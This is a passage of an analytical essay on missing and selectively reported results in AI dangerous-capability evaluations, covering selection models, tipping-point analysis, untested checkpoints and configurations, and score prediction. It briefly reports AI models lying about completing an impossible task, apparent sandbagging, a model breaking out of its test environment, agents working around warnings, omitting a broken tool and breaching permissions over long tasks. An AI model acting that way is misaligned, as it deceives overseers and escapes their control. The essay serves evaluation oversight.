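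Howe suggests using benchmark release dates as an instrument, since a report can't include a test released after it. But newer benchmarks tend to be harder, and models trained after a benchmark's release may have seen the answers, so the date can also affect the score. The most useful period is probably the few weeks after a release, when the new test is still inconvenient to run and a developer can skip it without attracting much comment. A lottery would be a better instrument than any of these. If an agency picked some models at random and pressed their developers hard for full results, the chance of publication would vary for a reason unrelated to the scores.

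When no instrument exists, it can help to use a proxy for the missing result, as Chen and colleagues do. The proxy must predict the result but, among models with the same result, be unrelated to whether that result is missing. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 150 developers were silent, and three accounts of their behaviour fitted the published results equally well. The proxy there could be a public chemistry test on which 80% of the unsafe published models and 20% of the safe ones score high. If 66 of the 150 models with missing results also score high, about 60 of them are unsafe, because 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 90 = 66. If results were missing at random, about 34 of the 150 would score high, and if all 150 were safe, 30 would. The method fails if developers consider the public chemistry score when deciding what to publish.

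Weaker proxies narrow the range but don't reduce it to one number. Chen and colleagues used language models to read customer-service conversations and guess the ratings that customers had not left. The resulting intervals were about 89% narrower than the worst-case bounds. A transcript of an unfinished agentic test could similarly narrow the range for the test's missing result.

### How well the correction works

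Howe tested Heckman's correction on simulated data, where the true values are known. Each simulation had 2,000 points, about half of them hidden, with far more hidden in some regions than in others. Howe checked 90% intervals in the regions where a point had at most a 30% chance of being visible. The table shows how often the intervals contained the true value when the correlation ρ was 0.9.

| Method | With an instrument | Without one |
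|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.4% | 28.8% |
| Heckman's two steps | 88.9% | 40.3% |
| Both equations fitted at once | 89.1% | 84.7% |

The uncorrected method was an ensemble, a group of neural networks whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. All the networks learned from the same selected data and made the same mistake, so their agreement did not indicate accuracy. Giving more weight to the under-represented points produced a worse result, only 43.1% even with the exact probability of selection for every point. That kind of reweighting recovered the right total in the earlier example of biology and chemistry tests, but those results were missing at random.

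The 84.7% in the last row is misleading because, without an instrument, fitting both equations at once gave very wide intervals around badly wrong estimates. The estimates were off by 0.58 on average, when the noise in the data had a standard deviation of 0.5, and the estimated correlation was 0.14 instead of 0.9. The two-step method was off by 0.78 without an instrument and 0.002 with one.

Howe generated the data from Heckman's equations, with normal errors, so the good results show that the correction works when its assumptions are true. The failures without an instrument are more informative, because they happened under the same favourable conditions.

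Howe also applied the model to real benchmark tables from Papers with Code, a website that collected results from machine-learning papers until it closed in 2025. Authors choose which datasets to report results on, and the tables contain no instrument. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation went to exactly 1 or −1, a sign that the method had failed. The direction of selection varied among the other estimates, which included 0.87 for one pair of image datasets and −0.90 for machine translation. The model would be even harder to apply to safety tests, which have far fewer published results and also lack an instrument.

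### Models of publication bias

Researchers in medicine and the social sciences have long had to account for unpublished studies. In 1992, Larry Hedges modelled the problem by giving each range of p-values its own probability of publication. John Copas adapted Heckman's selection model to collections of studies. In his version, more precise studies are more likely to be published, and the probability can also depend on a study's result. Because this selection process is hard to estimate from the published studies, Copas varied its parameters and checked how the conclusion changed.

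*Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) presents two ways to estimate how publication depends on the result. One uses replications. If two teams run the same experiment on separate samples and both always publish, the first team will get the higher result about as often as the second, so an imbalance shows that publication depends on the result.

Suppose developers and an outside lab test the same models with fresh samples of tasks, and the lab publishes everything. In 45 cases the developer's score is below the capability threshold and the lab's is above it, and in 20 cases it is the other way round. Developers are then 45/20 = 2.25 times as likely to publish a score below the threshold as one above it. This ratio would settle the example of the 150 silent developers. If p is the share of safe results that developers publish, then:

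810/p + 40/(p/2.25) = 1,000

The solution is p = 90%, so developers publish 40% of unsafe results, and 60 of the models without published results are unsafe. The calculation requires the total of 1,000 tests as well as the ratio, because the replications alone would fit rates of 45% and 20% just as well as rates of 90% and 40%.

Existing data don't allow this yet. Reuel and colleagues found 180 cases with scores from both a developer and an outsider, but in these cases the developers did not report their basic settings. A developer that gets better performance from its own model than outsiders can will report higher scores, which could hide the suppression of dangerous ones.

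Andrews and Kasy's other method compares studies of different sizes. Without selection, results from small studies should look like those from large ones with extra noise added. The method assumes that a study's size is unrelated to the true effect. This assumption is doubtful for AI tests, because a developer has good reason to test a worrying model more thoroughly.

Andrews and Kasy estimated that statistically significant results in experimental economics and psychology were over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. In research on minimum wages, results showing a significant loss of jobs were about three times as likely to be published. In research on deworming, insignificant results seemed more likely to be published, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no selection. An analyst who had assumed that selection favoured significant results there might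 have increased the error.

### Selection that leaves no trace

Some selective reporting cannot be detected from published results, however many there are. Faridani (2026) proves this in *When is p-hacking detectable?* by constructing cases where selective and honest reporting give identical distributions of results.

In one case, a researcher runs two tests and reports the higher result. For a dangerous ability, the equivalent is to publish the lower of two scores. Let A be the model's true ability and B and C the luck in two runs, with all three following the same normal distribution. The published score is A + min(B, C). Honest developers who run one test each would produce exactly the same distribution of published scores if their luck were distributed like A and their models' abilities like min(B, C). No statistical test could then tell the two groups apart, even though the honest developers'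 models are less capable.

Faridani shows that publishing the most favourable of several scores leaves no trace in the published scores if the true values include enough normal variation. For a developer that publishes the lowest of five independent 100-task scores, a standard deviation of about 4.5 points between models would be enough, and real models often differ by more than that.

In another case, a journal editor is more likely to publish a result if it probably reflects a true effect above some level. The published results then look exactly like unselected results from a field where every true effect is above that level. In Faridani's example, where the level is zero, a third of the published results come from negative effects. So the published results alone can't put an upper limit on how much selection has distorted them.

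Cruder behaviour can be detected. If researchers run a second test only when the first result misses a threshold, the distribution of results has a visible jump at that threshold. Faridani designed a test that, with enough data, detects every detectable kind of selection. It found distortions in 641 economics articles but none in a collection of 5,310 large medical trials. The medical result is only mildly reassuring, because some kinds of selection are undetectable and any test will usually miss selection by a small minority of researchers. With only 100 published results, that minority could be about one in ten.

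The proof doesn't cover replications, so it doesn't apply to Andrews and Kasy's first method, which uses them. Faridani also notes that if readers know what share of results gets published, they can calculate limits on the size of the bias, as Copas and Jackson showed in 2004. This is another reason for developers to list the tests they have run, even without the scores.

### How much hidden selection a score can survive

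When every score is public, an analyst can estimate directly how much luck helped the winner. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes one method, in which the analyst repeatedly splits a benchmark's tasks in half at random, picks the top models on one half and checks their scores on the other. This method doesn't help if a developer keeps its losing scores private.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many private versions a developer could have tested before its published lead stopped being convincing, rather than estimating how many it did test. The answer depends on how similar the versions are, because testing near-copies gives fewer chances of a high score by luck. For the degrees of similarity they consider, the 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4 would be equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent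 tries.

Outsiders can't observe that similarity, so Yang and Chen report a curve instead of a single number. For example, a lead might hold with up to 17 hidden versions if their scores have a correlation of at least 0.56. Estimating the correlation from public models is hard. In one family of models, it was 0.90 across individual questions but 0.46 for the average score that determines the ranking, because a small mathematics benchmark contributed most of the noise in that average.

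An audit of a public leaderboard found that hidden selection was a secondary problem. Of 394 claims that one model was better than the next in the ranking, 391 lacked statistical support even assuming that each developer had tested only one version.

The same approach works for a capability threshold. In the invented grid from the start, Standard solved 35 of 100 biological tasks, and the threshold was 50. Suppose the developer ran the test several times with fresh tasks and published only the lowest score. A model exactly at the threshold would score 35 or less in about 0.18% of runs. The chance of at least one such score in 29 runs is still below 5%, so the published score is strong evidence that the model is below the threshold unless the developer discarded at least 29 other runs. A published score of 40 would be much weaker evidence. A model at the threshold scores 40 or less in about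 2.8% of runs, so a single discarded run raises the chance of publishing such a score above 5%.

### Finding the tipping point

A tipping-point analysis applies the same idea to missing tasks. The analyst calculates how much worse the missing results would have to be than the observed ones to change the conclusion, then judges whether a difference that large is plausible.

Suppose a developer runs 80 of 100 tasks, the model solves eight, and the capability threshold is 15%. The model reaches the threshold if it would solve seven of the 20 missing tasks:

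(15 − 8) / 20 = 35%

The observed rate is 10%, so the model's rate on the missing tasks would have to be 3.5 times as high. The table also includes two earlier examples: the invented Max configuration and OpenAI's test of practical biological knowledge, in which GPT-6 Astra refused 16 of 60 questions.

| Test | Observed rate | Missing | Needed to reach the threshold | Rate needed on missing tasks | Compared with observed rate |
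|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, threshold 15 | 8 of 80 (10%) | 20 | 7 | 35% | 3.5 times |
| Max, network attacks, threshold 50 | 9 of 40 (22.5%) | 60 | 41 | 68% | 3.0 times |
| Astra, biology, threshold 48 | 38 of 44 (86%) | 16 | 10 | 62.5% | 0.7 times |

Astra would reach the threshold even if it did considerably worse on the refused questions than on the ones it answered. Anyone arguing that it was below the threshold would need a reason to think the refused questions were much harder for it.

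Whether 35% is plausible in the first example depends on why the 20 tasks are missing. If a server crash removed them at random and the model's true success rate is 10%, the chance that it would solve seven or more of them is about 0.2%. If the developer ran the easy tasks first, the missing ones are probably harder, which makes 35% even less likely. But if staff stopped the test because the model had started to succeed, 35% would be plausible. Earlier models' results on the same 20 tasks would help show whether those tasks are unusually easy.

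The ratio can mislead when the observed rate is very low. If the model had solved one of the 80 tasks, it would need to solve 14 of the missing 20, or 70%, which is 56 times the observed rate. A handful of tasks of a different kind could produce that ratio, even though it sounds impossible. It is better to report the 70% as well and ask whether it is believable.

The conclusion also has to match the claim in the safety case. The 35% applies to a claim about these 100 tasks. Suppose instead that the tasks are a random sample from a much larger pool, and the developer wants 95% confidence that the model would solve less than 15% of the pool. If the model solved none of the missing 20 tasks, its total would be eight out of 100, which is barely low enough to support that claim. A single solved task among the missing 20 would make the total too high. The eight solved out of 80 don't support the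 claim either, so the developer's test is too small as well as incomplete.

### What drug trials do about dropouts

Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades, because patients often leave trials for reasons connected with the treatment. The US National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) made 18 recommendations. It recommended preventing gaps over correcting them, since every correction rests on assumptions that nobody can check. It also called for sensitivity analysis to be mandatory in trial reports.

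The current international standard is the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), or E9(R1), from the ICH, a council that writes common guidelines for drug regulators. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020) brought the guideline into effect in Europe that July, and the FDA's *E9(R1) statistical principles for clinical trials* (2021) issued it as guidance in the United States.

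The ICH guideline distinguishes stopping the drug from leaving the trial, which people often confuse. A patient who stops taking the drug can still come in for measurements, but one who leaves the trial can't. ICH treats only uncollected measurements as missing data. Stopping the drug may itself reveal something about the treatment, and one strategy the guideline permits is to count it as part of the outcome, for example by counting patients who stop because of side effects as treatment failures. This resembles the fail rule, but the researchers aren't guessing at a missing value, because a drug that people can't tolerate has not worked for them.

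Which results are missing therefore depends on what is being measured. When Astra refuses a question, the refusal is a complete result for the finished product but a missing result for the model without its safeguards. OpenAI's lower score, which counts refusals as unsolved, is a fair measure of the product as sold, and only the score for the model without safeguards has missing results to fill in.

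Counting dropouts as failures is cautious in a drug trial, where failure counts against the drug, but it can hide danger in an uplift trial. Suppose 50 novices try a laboratory task with a model's help and 50 try it without. With the model, 15 succeed and 15 drop out; without it, 10 succeed and five drop out. If all the dropouts count as failures, the success rates are 30% and 20%, an uplift of 10 points. If the 15 dropouts with the model would have succeeded and the other five would not have, the uplift is 40 points. A developer that copied the convention from medicine without considering which way it biases the result would be applying the pass rule.

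That trial also has two of the warning signs that the National Research Council associates with trials that fail because of missing data. The proportion of missing results is two to three times the difference between the groups (here 20% against 10 points), and one group has lost many more people than the other. Another sign is having no record of why people left.

These rules cover gaps within a trial that took place. For an untested hazard, an analyst can still state the tipping point, which is the threshold, but has no observed rate to compare it with. ICH warns that if a sensitivity analysis can't properly explore how the assumptions might fail, the whole analysis may be unacceptable as a basis for a decision.

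### Why one filled-in value overstates certainty

For years, clinical trials usually handled dropouts by copying each patient's last measurement into the later gaps. The National Research Council advised against using this as the main method unless there is a scientific reason to believe patients stay the same after leaving. A developer that reuses an old checkpoint's score for a new one likewise assumes that the model has stayed the same.

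Even a well-chosen value makes the estimate look more precise than it is if the analyst then treats it as a real observation. In the test with eight tasks solved out of 80, filling the 20 gaps at the observed rate of 10% adds two solved tasks and makes the score 10 out of 100. The usual formula gives a standard error of 3.0 points for 100 results, but the developer has only 80 real results, so the correct figure is about 3.4.

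Multiple imputation avoids this by filling the gaps several times with different plausible values. Suppose five rounds give total scores of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. The average is still 10, but the analyst adds the variation between the rounds to the ordinary sampling error:

total variance = average variance within rounds + (1 + 1/5) × variance between rounds

= 9.0 + 1.2 × 2.5 = 12.0

The standard error is the square root, about 3.5 points. The method's reliability depends on the process that generates the values. If all five rounds assume that the missing tasks resemble the observed ones, the result does not account for the possibility that they differ, and the analyst still needs a tipping-point analysis to explore that possibility.

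### What an evaluation report would have to publish

Readers could do most of these calculations themselves if developers gave them the right figures. For each hazard and configuration, a report would need to include:

- how many tasks the developer planned, ran and saw solved, before applying any rule to the missing ones
- why each result is missing, with the reason recorded at the time
- what is known about the missing tasks, including their difficulty and how earlier models did on them
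- the threshold and the rule for missing results, and whether the developer chose them before seeing the scores
- every test the developer started and the number of repeat runs, including those whose scores remain private
- the tipping point, with an argument for why the missing results probably fall short of it

Almost none of this would reveal dangerous information, since counts and reasons don't disclose the questions. OpenAI already publishes some of it, such as its scores with refusals counted both ways. Recording reasons properly takes more effort than it seems. ICH gives the example of a patient recorded as "loss to follow-up" who had stopped treatment because the drug wasn't working. On a system card, "infrastructure problems" could similarly mean a power cut or a model that kept breaking out of its test environment.

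A tipping point doesn't determine what a developer should do when the missing results could plausibly reach it. The National Research Council listed decision rules based on sensitivity analyses among the subjects that still needed research. It did recommend following up a random sample of the people who dropped out, which trials had rarely done. The equivalent for an AI test can take very little work. In the example with 20 missing tasks, the developer could pick six of them at random and run them. If the model could solve seven or more of the 20, it would fail all six less than 5% of the time, so six unsolved tasks would be good evidence that it is below the threshold.

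## Estimating results for untested checkpoints and configurations

A developer with no result for the model it is about to release often has one for a similar version, such as a checkpoint from two weeks earlier or the same checkpoint with less computing time. System cards regularly use that result as an estimate, usually calling the tested version "representative" or its scores "strong proxies". This is a form of the imputation rule. It can be reasonable, but system cards seldom give the argument needed to justify it.

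### The argument in three premises

To carry a result over from a tested version to a released one, a developer has to establish that:

- the two versions differ in only a few known ways
- those differences have little effect on the hazard in question
- the tested score is far enough below the capability threshold to absorb whatever effect they do have

The three premises fit into one inequality:

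tested score + largest plausible gain < capability threshold

In the invented grid, Standard solved 35 of 100 biological tasks, the threshold is 50, and nobody ran the test on Max. Max is below the threshold if its extra computing time adds fewer than 15 solved tasks. If the 100 tasks are a sample from a much larger pool, sampling error makes that margin smaller. At 95% confidence, Standard could solve up to about 44% of the pool, so a gain of about six percentage points could bring Max to the threshold.

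To support its figure for the largest plausible gain, the developer can run some tests on both versions and compare the scores, or it can point to what changed between the versions and explain why the change shouldn't matter. The explanation takes less work but is easier to get wrong.

### Near-final checkpoints

In December 2024, OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 with a system card in which the model often did worse than its preview version. An OpenAI employee who posts as "Roon" explained that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities on an earlier checkpoint, which followed instructions less well, and that the released model was better. In a version of the card published later that month, OpenAI called the tested checkpoint near-final and described the later changes as incremental. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI called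 its results a lower bound, but that deciding to release a model requires an upper bound.

The objection is strong here because results on agentic tests depend heavily on following instructions. Even if the change to o1's training was small, it could plausibly have produced a large gain. METR, which also tested o1, estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, for example because the model used its tools incorrectly. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks and 70% of its 60 failures are of this kind. A version that follows instructions better could then solve up to 82 with no new knowledge.

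The practice continued in February 2026, when Irregular and Apollo Research each tested what OpenAI called a "near-final, representative version" of GPT-5.3-Codex. In its accounts of these tests, OpenAI doesn't explain what it changed afterwards or how it knew the version was representative.

Later cards allow a rough check on how much a model changes between versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers an August update to Sol and Luna, two models first released in July. It also gives scores for successive versions of an older model, GPT-5.5 Instant.

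| What OpenAI measured | Versions compared | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which proteins bind | GPT-5.6 Sol, July and August | 7.6% | 5.3% |
| Designing DNA sequences | GPT-5.6 Sol, July and August | 13.7% | 12.6% |
| Safe answers to dual-use biology requests | GPT-5.6 Sol, July and August | 91.1% | 94.5% |
| Safe answers on sexual content | GPT-5.5 Instant, original and May update | 83.6% | 98.9% |
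| Safe answers on gore | GPT-5.5 Instant, original and May update | 60.4% | 79.7% |

The two ability scores barely changed and were far from their thresholds of 30% and 90%, while the share of safe answers changed by as much as 19 points in a single update. Five comparisons are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern makes sense because developers use the last stages of training largely to adjust how a model behaves. Irregular's ability scores for GPT-5.3-Codex are therefore more likely to hold for the released model than Apollo's findings on how often the model acts deceptively.

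For the August update, OpenAI again took its cybersecurity results from near-final checkpoints, but this time it explained that it had added no new training "designed to advance cyber capabilities" between those checkpoints and the released models. This is better than just calling the checkpoints "representative", but it doesn't cover training designed for other purposes. When GPT-5.5 solved 14 of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios, up from 11 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI attributed the improvement to the model's persistence. A developer could easily improve a model's network attacks by accident while training it to be more persistent at ordinary office work.

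Testing each new checkpoint avoids the need to estimate its results. SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the released model, and planned to repeat its evaluations on the final version. Anthropic has also given outside testers more than one snapshot. According to miclchen, AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before launch, and Apollo received two checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 two days apart.

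A developer that has results from several snapshots can measure the change instead of assuming it, provided it looks at the trend. If three successive snapshots solve 28, 31 and 35 of 100 tasks, the final model will probably solve more than 35, so the average of about 31 would be a poor estimate.

### The same model with more computing

GPT-5.4 Pro, which had no safety card of its own, is the best-known untested configuration. To show what was at stake, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* compared its published scores with those of the two leading rivals:

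| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.3% | 94.4% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 44.4% | 42.7% | 40.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 51.4% | 58.7% | 53.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 77.1% | 83.3% | 68.8% |
| BrowseComp (finding facts online) | 85.9% | 89.3% | 84.0% |

Pro leads on four of the five, although one lead is a tenth of a point and the companies gave their models different tools. The critics therefore expected Pro to also be the best model in the world at troubleshooting virology experiments. They still thought a catastrophe highly unlikely, mainly because OpenAI filters everything its models produce.

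The table supports the critics' claim that Pro was a frontier system. But a safety case needs the size of Pro's gain over GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version OpenAI had tested, and the table doesn't show it. The critics had found such a gain by accident in the previous generation, when they spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking and noticed that Pro did considerably better.

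They later added a correction that OpenAI had released Pro versions without separate safety cards since at least o3-pro, and that other people had already complained about it. One reader also explained that Pro probably gets more out of the same model by using software that collects several lines of reasoning and selects the best. Outsiders could roughly imitate this by asking the ordinary model the same question many times. If OpenAI has shown that the ordinary model is safe even when attackers build such software around it, OpenAI's own version of the software adds no new danger.

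The logic is sound, but it requires tests of the ordinary model that use software at least as good as Pro's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) provides a check. As with GPT-5, the company mostly relied on the ordinary model's results but tested Pro separately in certain cases. Combined with figures from the August card, the results for three biology tests are:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Difference |
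|---|---|---|---|
| Biochemistry knowledge | 32.3% | 39.3% | +6.9 |
| Designing DNA sequences | 13.8% | 16.5% | +2.7 |
| Predicting which proteins bind | 0.4% | 0.0% | −0.4 |

In biochemistry, the extra computing raised the score about five times as much as the step from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5 did (1.35 points). It made little difference on the other two tests, so a gain in one ability does not reliably predict the gain in another, even within biology.

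The proxy failed on the test of practical know-how about biological weapons. With refusals excluded, GPT-5.5 scored below the experts' 80%, while Pro answered 49 of 60 questions correctly (81.67%), one more than it needed to match them. This made no practical difference, because OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as having reached its High threshold in biology. Mowshowitz, reviewing the card in *GPT 5.5*, thought testing Pro only where it matters was fine in most cases. That seems right when the ordinary model is either far below a threshold or already above it. The invented Max has room for a gain of about six points, which a gain as large as the one in biochemistry would slightly exceed.

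OpenAI also skipped one cybersecurity test for Pro because GPT-5.5 had already saturated it. This was sensible, but it left Pro's real ability unmeasured. OpenAI relied on a more open-ended test to rule out the Critical level, running GPT-5.5 with a lot of compute against real software. Testing the strongest configuration first is generally a better policy, because its result usually applies to the weaker ones too.

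Even the strongest setting available to customers may not show everything a model can do. In the August card, OpenAI says it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to get an "upper bound", and later describes the same evaluations as a lower bound. The results can be an upper bound for lower reasoning settings and still be a lower bound on what the model could do with better software or longer runs. When AISI tested GPT-5.5 on cyberattacks, performance was still improving when attempts reached AISI's limits of 50 million tokens (roughly, word fragments) on short tasks and 100 million on simulated networks.

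### The same model in a new product

New software can change how a model behaves as well as what it can do. In September 2026, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, work for long periods and follow up on tasks by email or text message. Although the checkpoint was the same, OpenAI repeated many of the alignment tests with the new software or with simulated time budgets of up to a year, instead of reusing Astra's results.

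Most results at the maximum reasoning budget carried over to the time budgets. Astra worked around a warning in 17.4% of runs at its maximum reasoning budget and in 15.0% to 17.2% of runs under the time budgets. The rate at which it failed to mention a broken search tool rose from 1.6% to about 3%, which is still low.

OpenAI also wrote new tests for situations the earlier ones had not covered. In one, an agent has to remember what it may and may not do while working through a series of related tasks. With five tasks between the first and the last, OpenAI's graders flagged 8.6% of the runs, and with ten they flagged 19.7%. None of the violations was severe. But an agent that works for months will handle far more than ten tasks, and two measurements are too few to predict the rate after 100.

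### Skipping a test because the answer seems clear

A developer can also argue that a missing result couldn't change its decision. In one of two examples from the August update, OpenAI didn't test whether the new Sol could speed up AI research, because the new version resembled the July version on several general tests and the July version was below the threshold. This is the same three-premise argument, except that it relies on measured similarity instead of a description of the training.

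The other omission rests on a rule for combining results. OpenAI used three tests to decide whether a model had reached the Critical level in biology, and required a majority of them to exceed their thresholds. Two results were already below their thresholds, so the third could not change the verdict, and OpenAI didn't run it. But a reader who thinks one dangerous ability is enough to cause harm would not accept the majority rule, and would still need the third result.

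The skipped test was also the one on which the July version had come closest to the threshold. On that test, which involves predicting how altered virus shells would perform, it had scored 0.529 against a threshold of 0.600. Its other two scores were far from their thresholds. Later results suggest that OpenAI lost little information by skipping the test, because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, released in September, scored 0.528 and 0.534 on it.

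OpenAI made a similar argument for GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model released in September. It didn't test Luna for the Critical level in biology because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the High level, and GPT-5.6 Sol was below Critical. The argument's weak point is its assumption that models rank in the same order on different sets of tests. Astra is more capable than GPT-6 Sol overall, but GPT-6 Sol did better on two of the four Critical tests. Luna's margin below the threshold makes up for this weakness. On the virus-shell test, three models scored within 0.006 of one another, and Luna would have to beat them all by more than ten times that amount to reach the threshold.

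The thresholds can also change. Between April and August 2026, OpenAI lowered its threshold for predicting protein binding from 50% to 30% and raised its threshold for designing DNA from 80% to 90%. No model was close enough to either threshold for the change to matter. A developer that relies on an old margin should still recalculate it when the threshold changes.

### Alert thresholds and the next round of testing

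Google DeepMind builds the margin into its framework. Below each capability threshold it sets a lower "alert threshold". In its report on Gemini 2.5 (2025), the company explained that if a model stays below the alert threshold, it assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests will not reach the capability threshold. The EU's code of practice likewise makes some allowance for models similar to ones already assessed. In terms of the earlier inequality:

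alert threshold = capability threshold − largest gain expected before the next round

If the capability threshold is 50 tasks and the developer expects a gain of at most 15 before it tests again, the alert threshold is 35. The invented Standard, which solved exactly 35 tasks, would set off the alert.

This fills gaps for models that nobody has built yet, so the time between evaluation rounds matters as much as the score. A shorter interval allows a smaller margin. In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run a new round after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold in cybersecurity, the company responded by planning more frequent tests.

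The expected gain is hard to estimate because abilities don't always improve steadily. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long cyberattacks. GPT-5.4, released a month later, solved five, with an average success rate of 9%. By late April, GPT-5.5 had solved seven of 11, with an average success rate of 26%.

A company that tested in February and waited three months would have missed both increases, and it could not have predicted from a score of zero how fast the next models would improve. Part of the rise may come from changes in how Irregular ran the models.

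A larger jump came that summer in the difficulty of the mathematics problems that models can solve without writing out their reasoning. AISI measured difficulty as the time a person would need, and the figure rose from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol to 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, released in early September. AISI warned, however, that Astra may have seen some of the problems before. This ability matters for safety because unwritten reasoning is hard to monitor. To give warning of such a jump, an alert threshold would have had to be about an eighth of the capability threshold.

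Alert thresholds are still a good idea because setting one requires a company to state how much progress it expects. The company can then compare that estimate with the gains it observes between evaluation rounds and widen the margin if the estimate was too low.

### Predicting a score from other scores

When no close relative has a result, a developer can try to predict the missing score from the model's scores on other tests. Simple cases don't require software. For example, the August card has no result for GPT-5.6 Sol on a Cyber Range scenario called Online Retailer. All four other models in the comparison solved it, including the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna, so Sol very probably could too. OpenAI left the scenario out and reported that Sol solved 10 of 12 (83.3%). Counting it as solved gives 11 of 13 (84.6%). The same reasoning would have failed on Firewall Evasion, which Sol did not solve even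 though its predecessor, GPT-5.5, did.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, automate the idea with a program called BenchPress. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and had results for 2,604 of the 11,172 cells, or 23.3%. The program fills in the rest by assuming that two numbers describe each model and two describe each benchmark:

log(score / (1 − score)) ≈ a₁b₁ + a₂b₂

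Here a₁ and a₂ are the model's values, and b₁ and b₂ are the benchmark's. If a model has the values 1.0 and 0.5 and a benchmark has 1.2 and −0.8, the right-hand side is 0.8 and the predicted score is 69%. The logarithm keeps every prediction between 0% and 100%. It also treats a rise from 90% to 95% as about as large as one from 50% to 68%, which reflects how hard the last few points usually are to gain.

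To find the numbers, the program holds the benchmarks' values fixed and calculates the models' values that best fit the known scores. It then holds the models' values fixed, refits the benchmarks' values, and repeats the two steps. Mathematicians call this kind of problem matrix completion, and online shops and film services solve it to guess what a customer will like.

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid known scores and tried to recover them, they got the smallest error with two factors, which means describing each model with two numbers. In the parts of the table with no gaps, two factors explained over 90% of the variation between models.

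With two factors, BenchPress predicted hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points. A harder test simulated the release of each of 27 models. BenchPress used only data from before the model's release and five of the model's own scores to predict the rest, with a median error of 4.83 points. Predicted scores also put pairs of models in the right order 92.1% of the time, if near-ties within five points don't count as mistakes.

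These are good results, considering that changing the testing software alone can move a score by more than five points. They make BenchPress useful for deciding which tests to run first. A developer could also use it to check existing results. For example, a biology score 30 points below the prediction would be a reason to look for poor prompting or deliberate underperformance.

### Why accurate predictions cannot clear a dangerous ability

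A safety case depends on the rare large errors, which a median error does not reflect. The median would still be 4.6 if the worst tenth of predictions were wrong by 40 points.

Even if prediction errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of missing a dangerous ability grows with the number of predictions. A median error of 4.6 points would correspond to a standard deviation of about 6.8 points, so a model with a predicted score of 35 would have a 1.4% chance of being at or above a threshold of 50. A developer that filled 50 gaps with such predictions would have about an even chance of missing at least one dangerous ability, assuming the errors are independent.

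Zeng and Papailiopoulos partly address this by giving each prediction a 90% interval and an estimate of its reliability. An interval is much more useful than a median because a developer can check whether its upper end reaches the threshold. But by design, about one true score in ten will fall outside its interval. The program also sets the intervals' width using scores that someone chose to publish.

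The researchers measured BenchPress's error by hiding scores they already knew, so the 4.6-point figure applies to missing scores that resemble the known ones. They acknowledge that popular models and benchmarks are over-represented. They also removed every benchmark with scores for fewer than eight models, which would exclude most confidential tests of weapons knowledge. If developers withhold alarming scores, BenchPress's predictions will not account for them and will be too low for the models that matter most.

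In *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) point out that classical methods assume entries are missing at random and that real data violate this assumption in many ways. Their program, MatrixFormer, was trained on artificial tables, including some in which whether a value was missing depended on the value itself. It outputs a full range of possible values for each gap, which a safety case would need, but Saha and colleagues leave testing the accuracy of those ranges to future work. On four collections of language-model scores, including one from BenchPress, its predictions were better than a standard method's on two and worse on the other two. Training on artificial tables also can't show why a particular company left out a particular score.

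BenchPress also can't estimate results for the configurations discussed earlier, because it keeps only one setting per model, usually the one the developer advertises. Otherwise, it could predict one version's score almost directly from another's. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro would share a row, and so would the invented Standard and Max.

New abilities may also break the pattern that the program has learned. OpenAI gave three models from the GPT-6 family the same three cybersecurity tests:

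| Test | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (known software flaws) | 43% | 82% | 100% |
| Recently disclosed flaws | 0% | 5.5% | 31.5% |
| Sandbox Bench (22 targets) | 1 solved | 1 solved | 10 solved |

Suppose Astra's Sandbox Bench result were missing. Sol did almost twice as well as Luna on ExploitBench but no better on Sandbox Bench, so someone who relied on those two tests would have predicted about one solved target for Astra. The true number was ten. A program with dozens of scores for each model would have more evidence, including the scores in the second row, which suggest that Astra is different. But it would still be learning mostly from models that could hardly do the task.

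A model's behaviour is even harder to predict from its abilities. Apollo gave several OpenAI models an impossible programming task. GPT-5.4 lied about having completed it in 7% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 29%, although GPT-5.5 showed no deception on Apollo's other tests of covert action. A reader could not have predicted that increase from the two models' mathematics or coding scores.

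## Hazards for which no test exists

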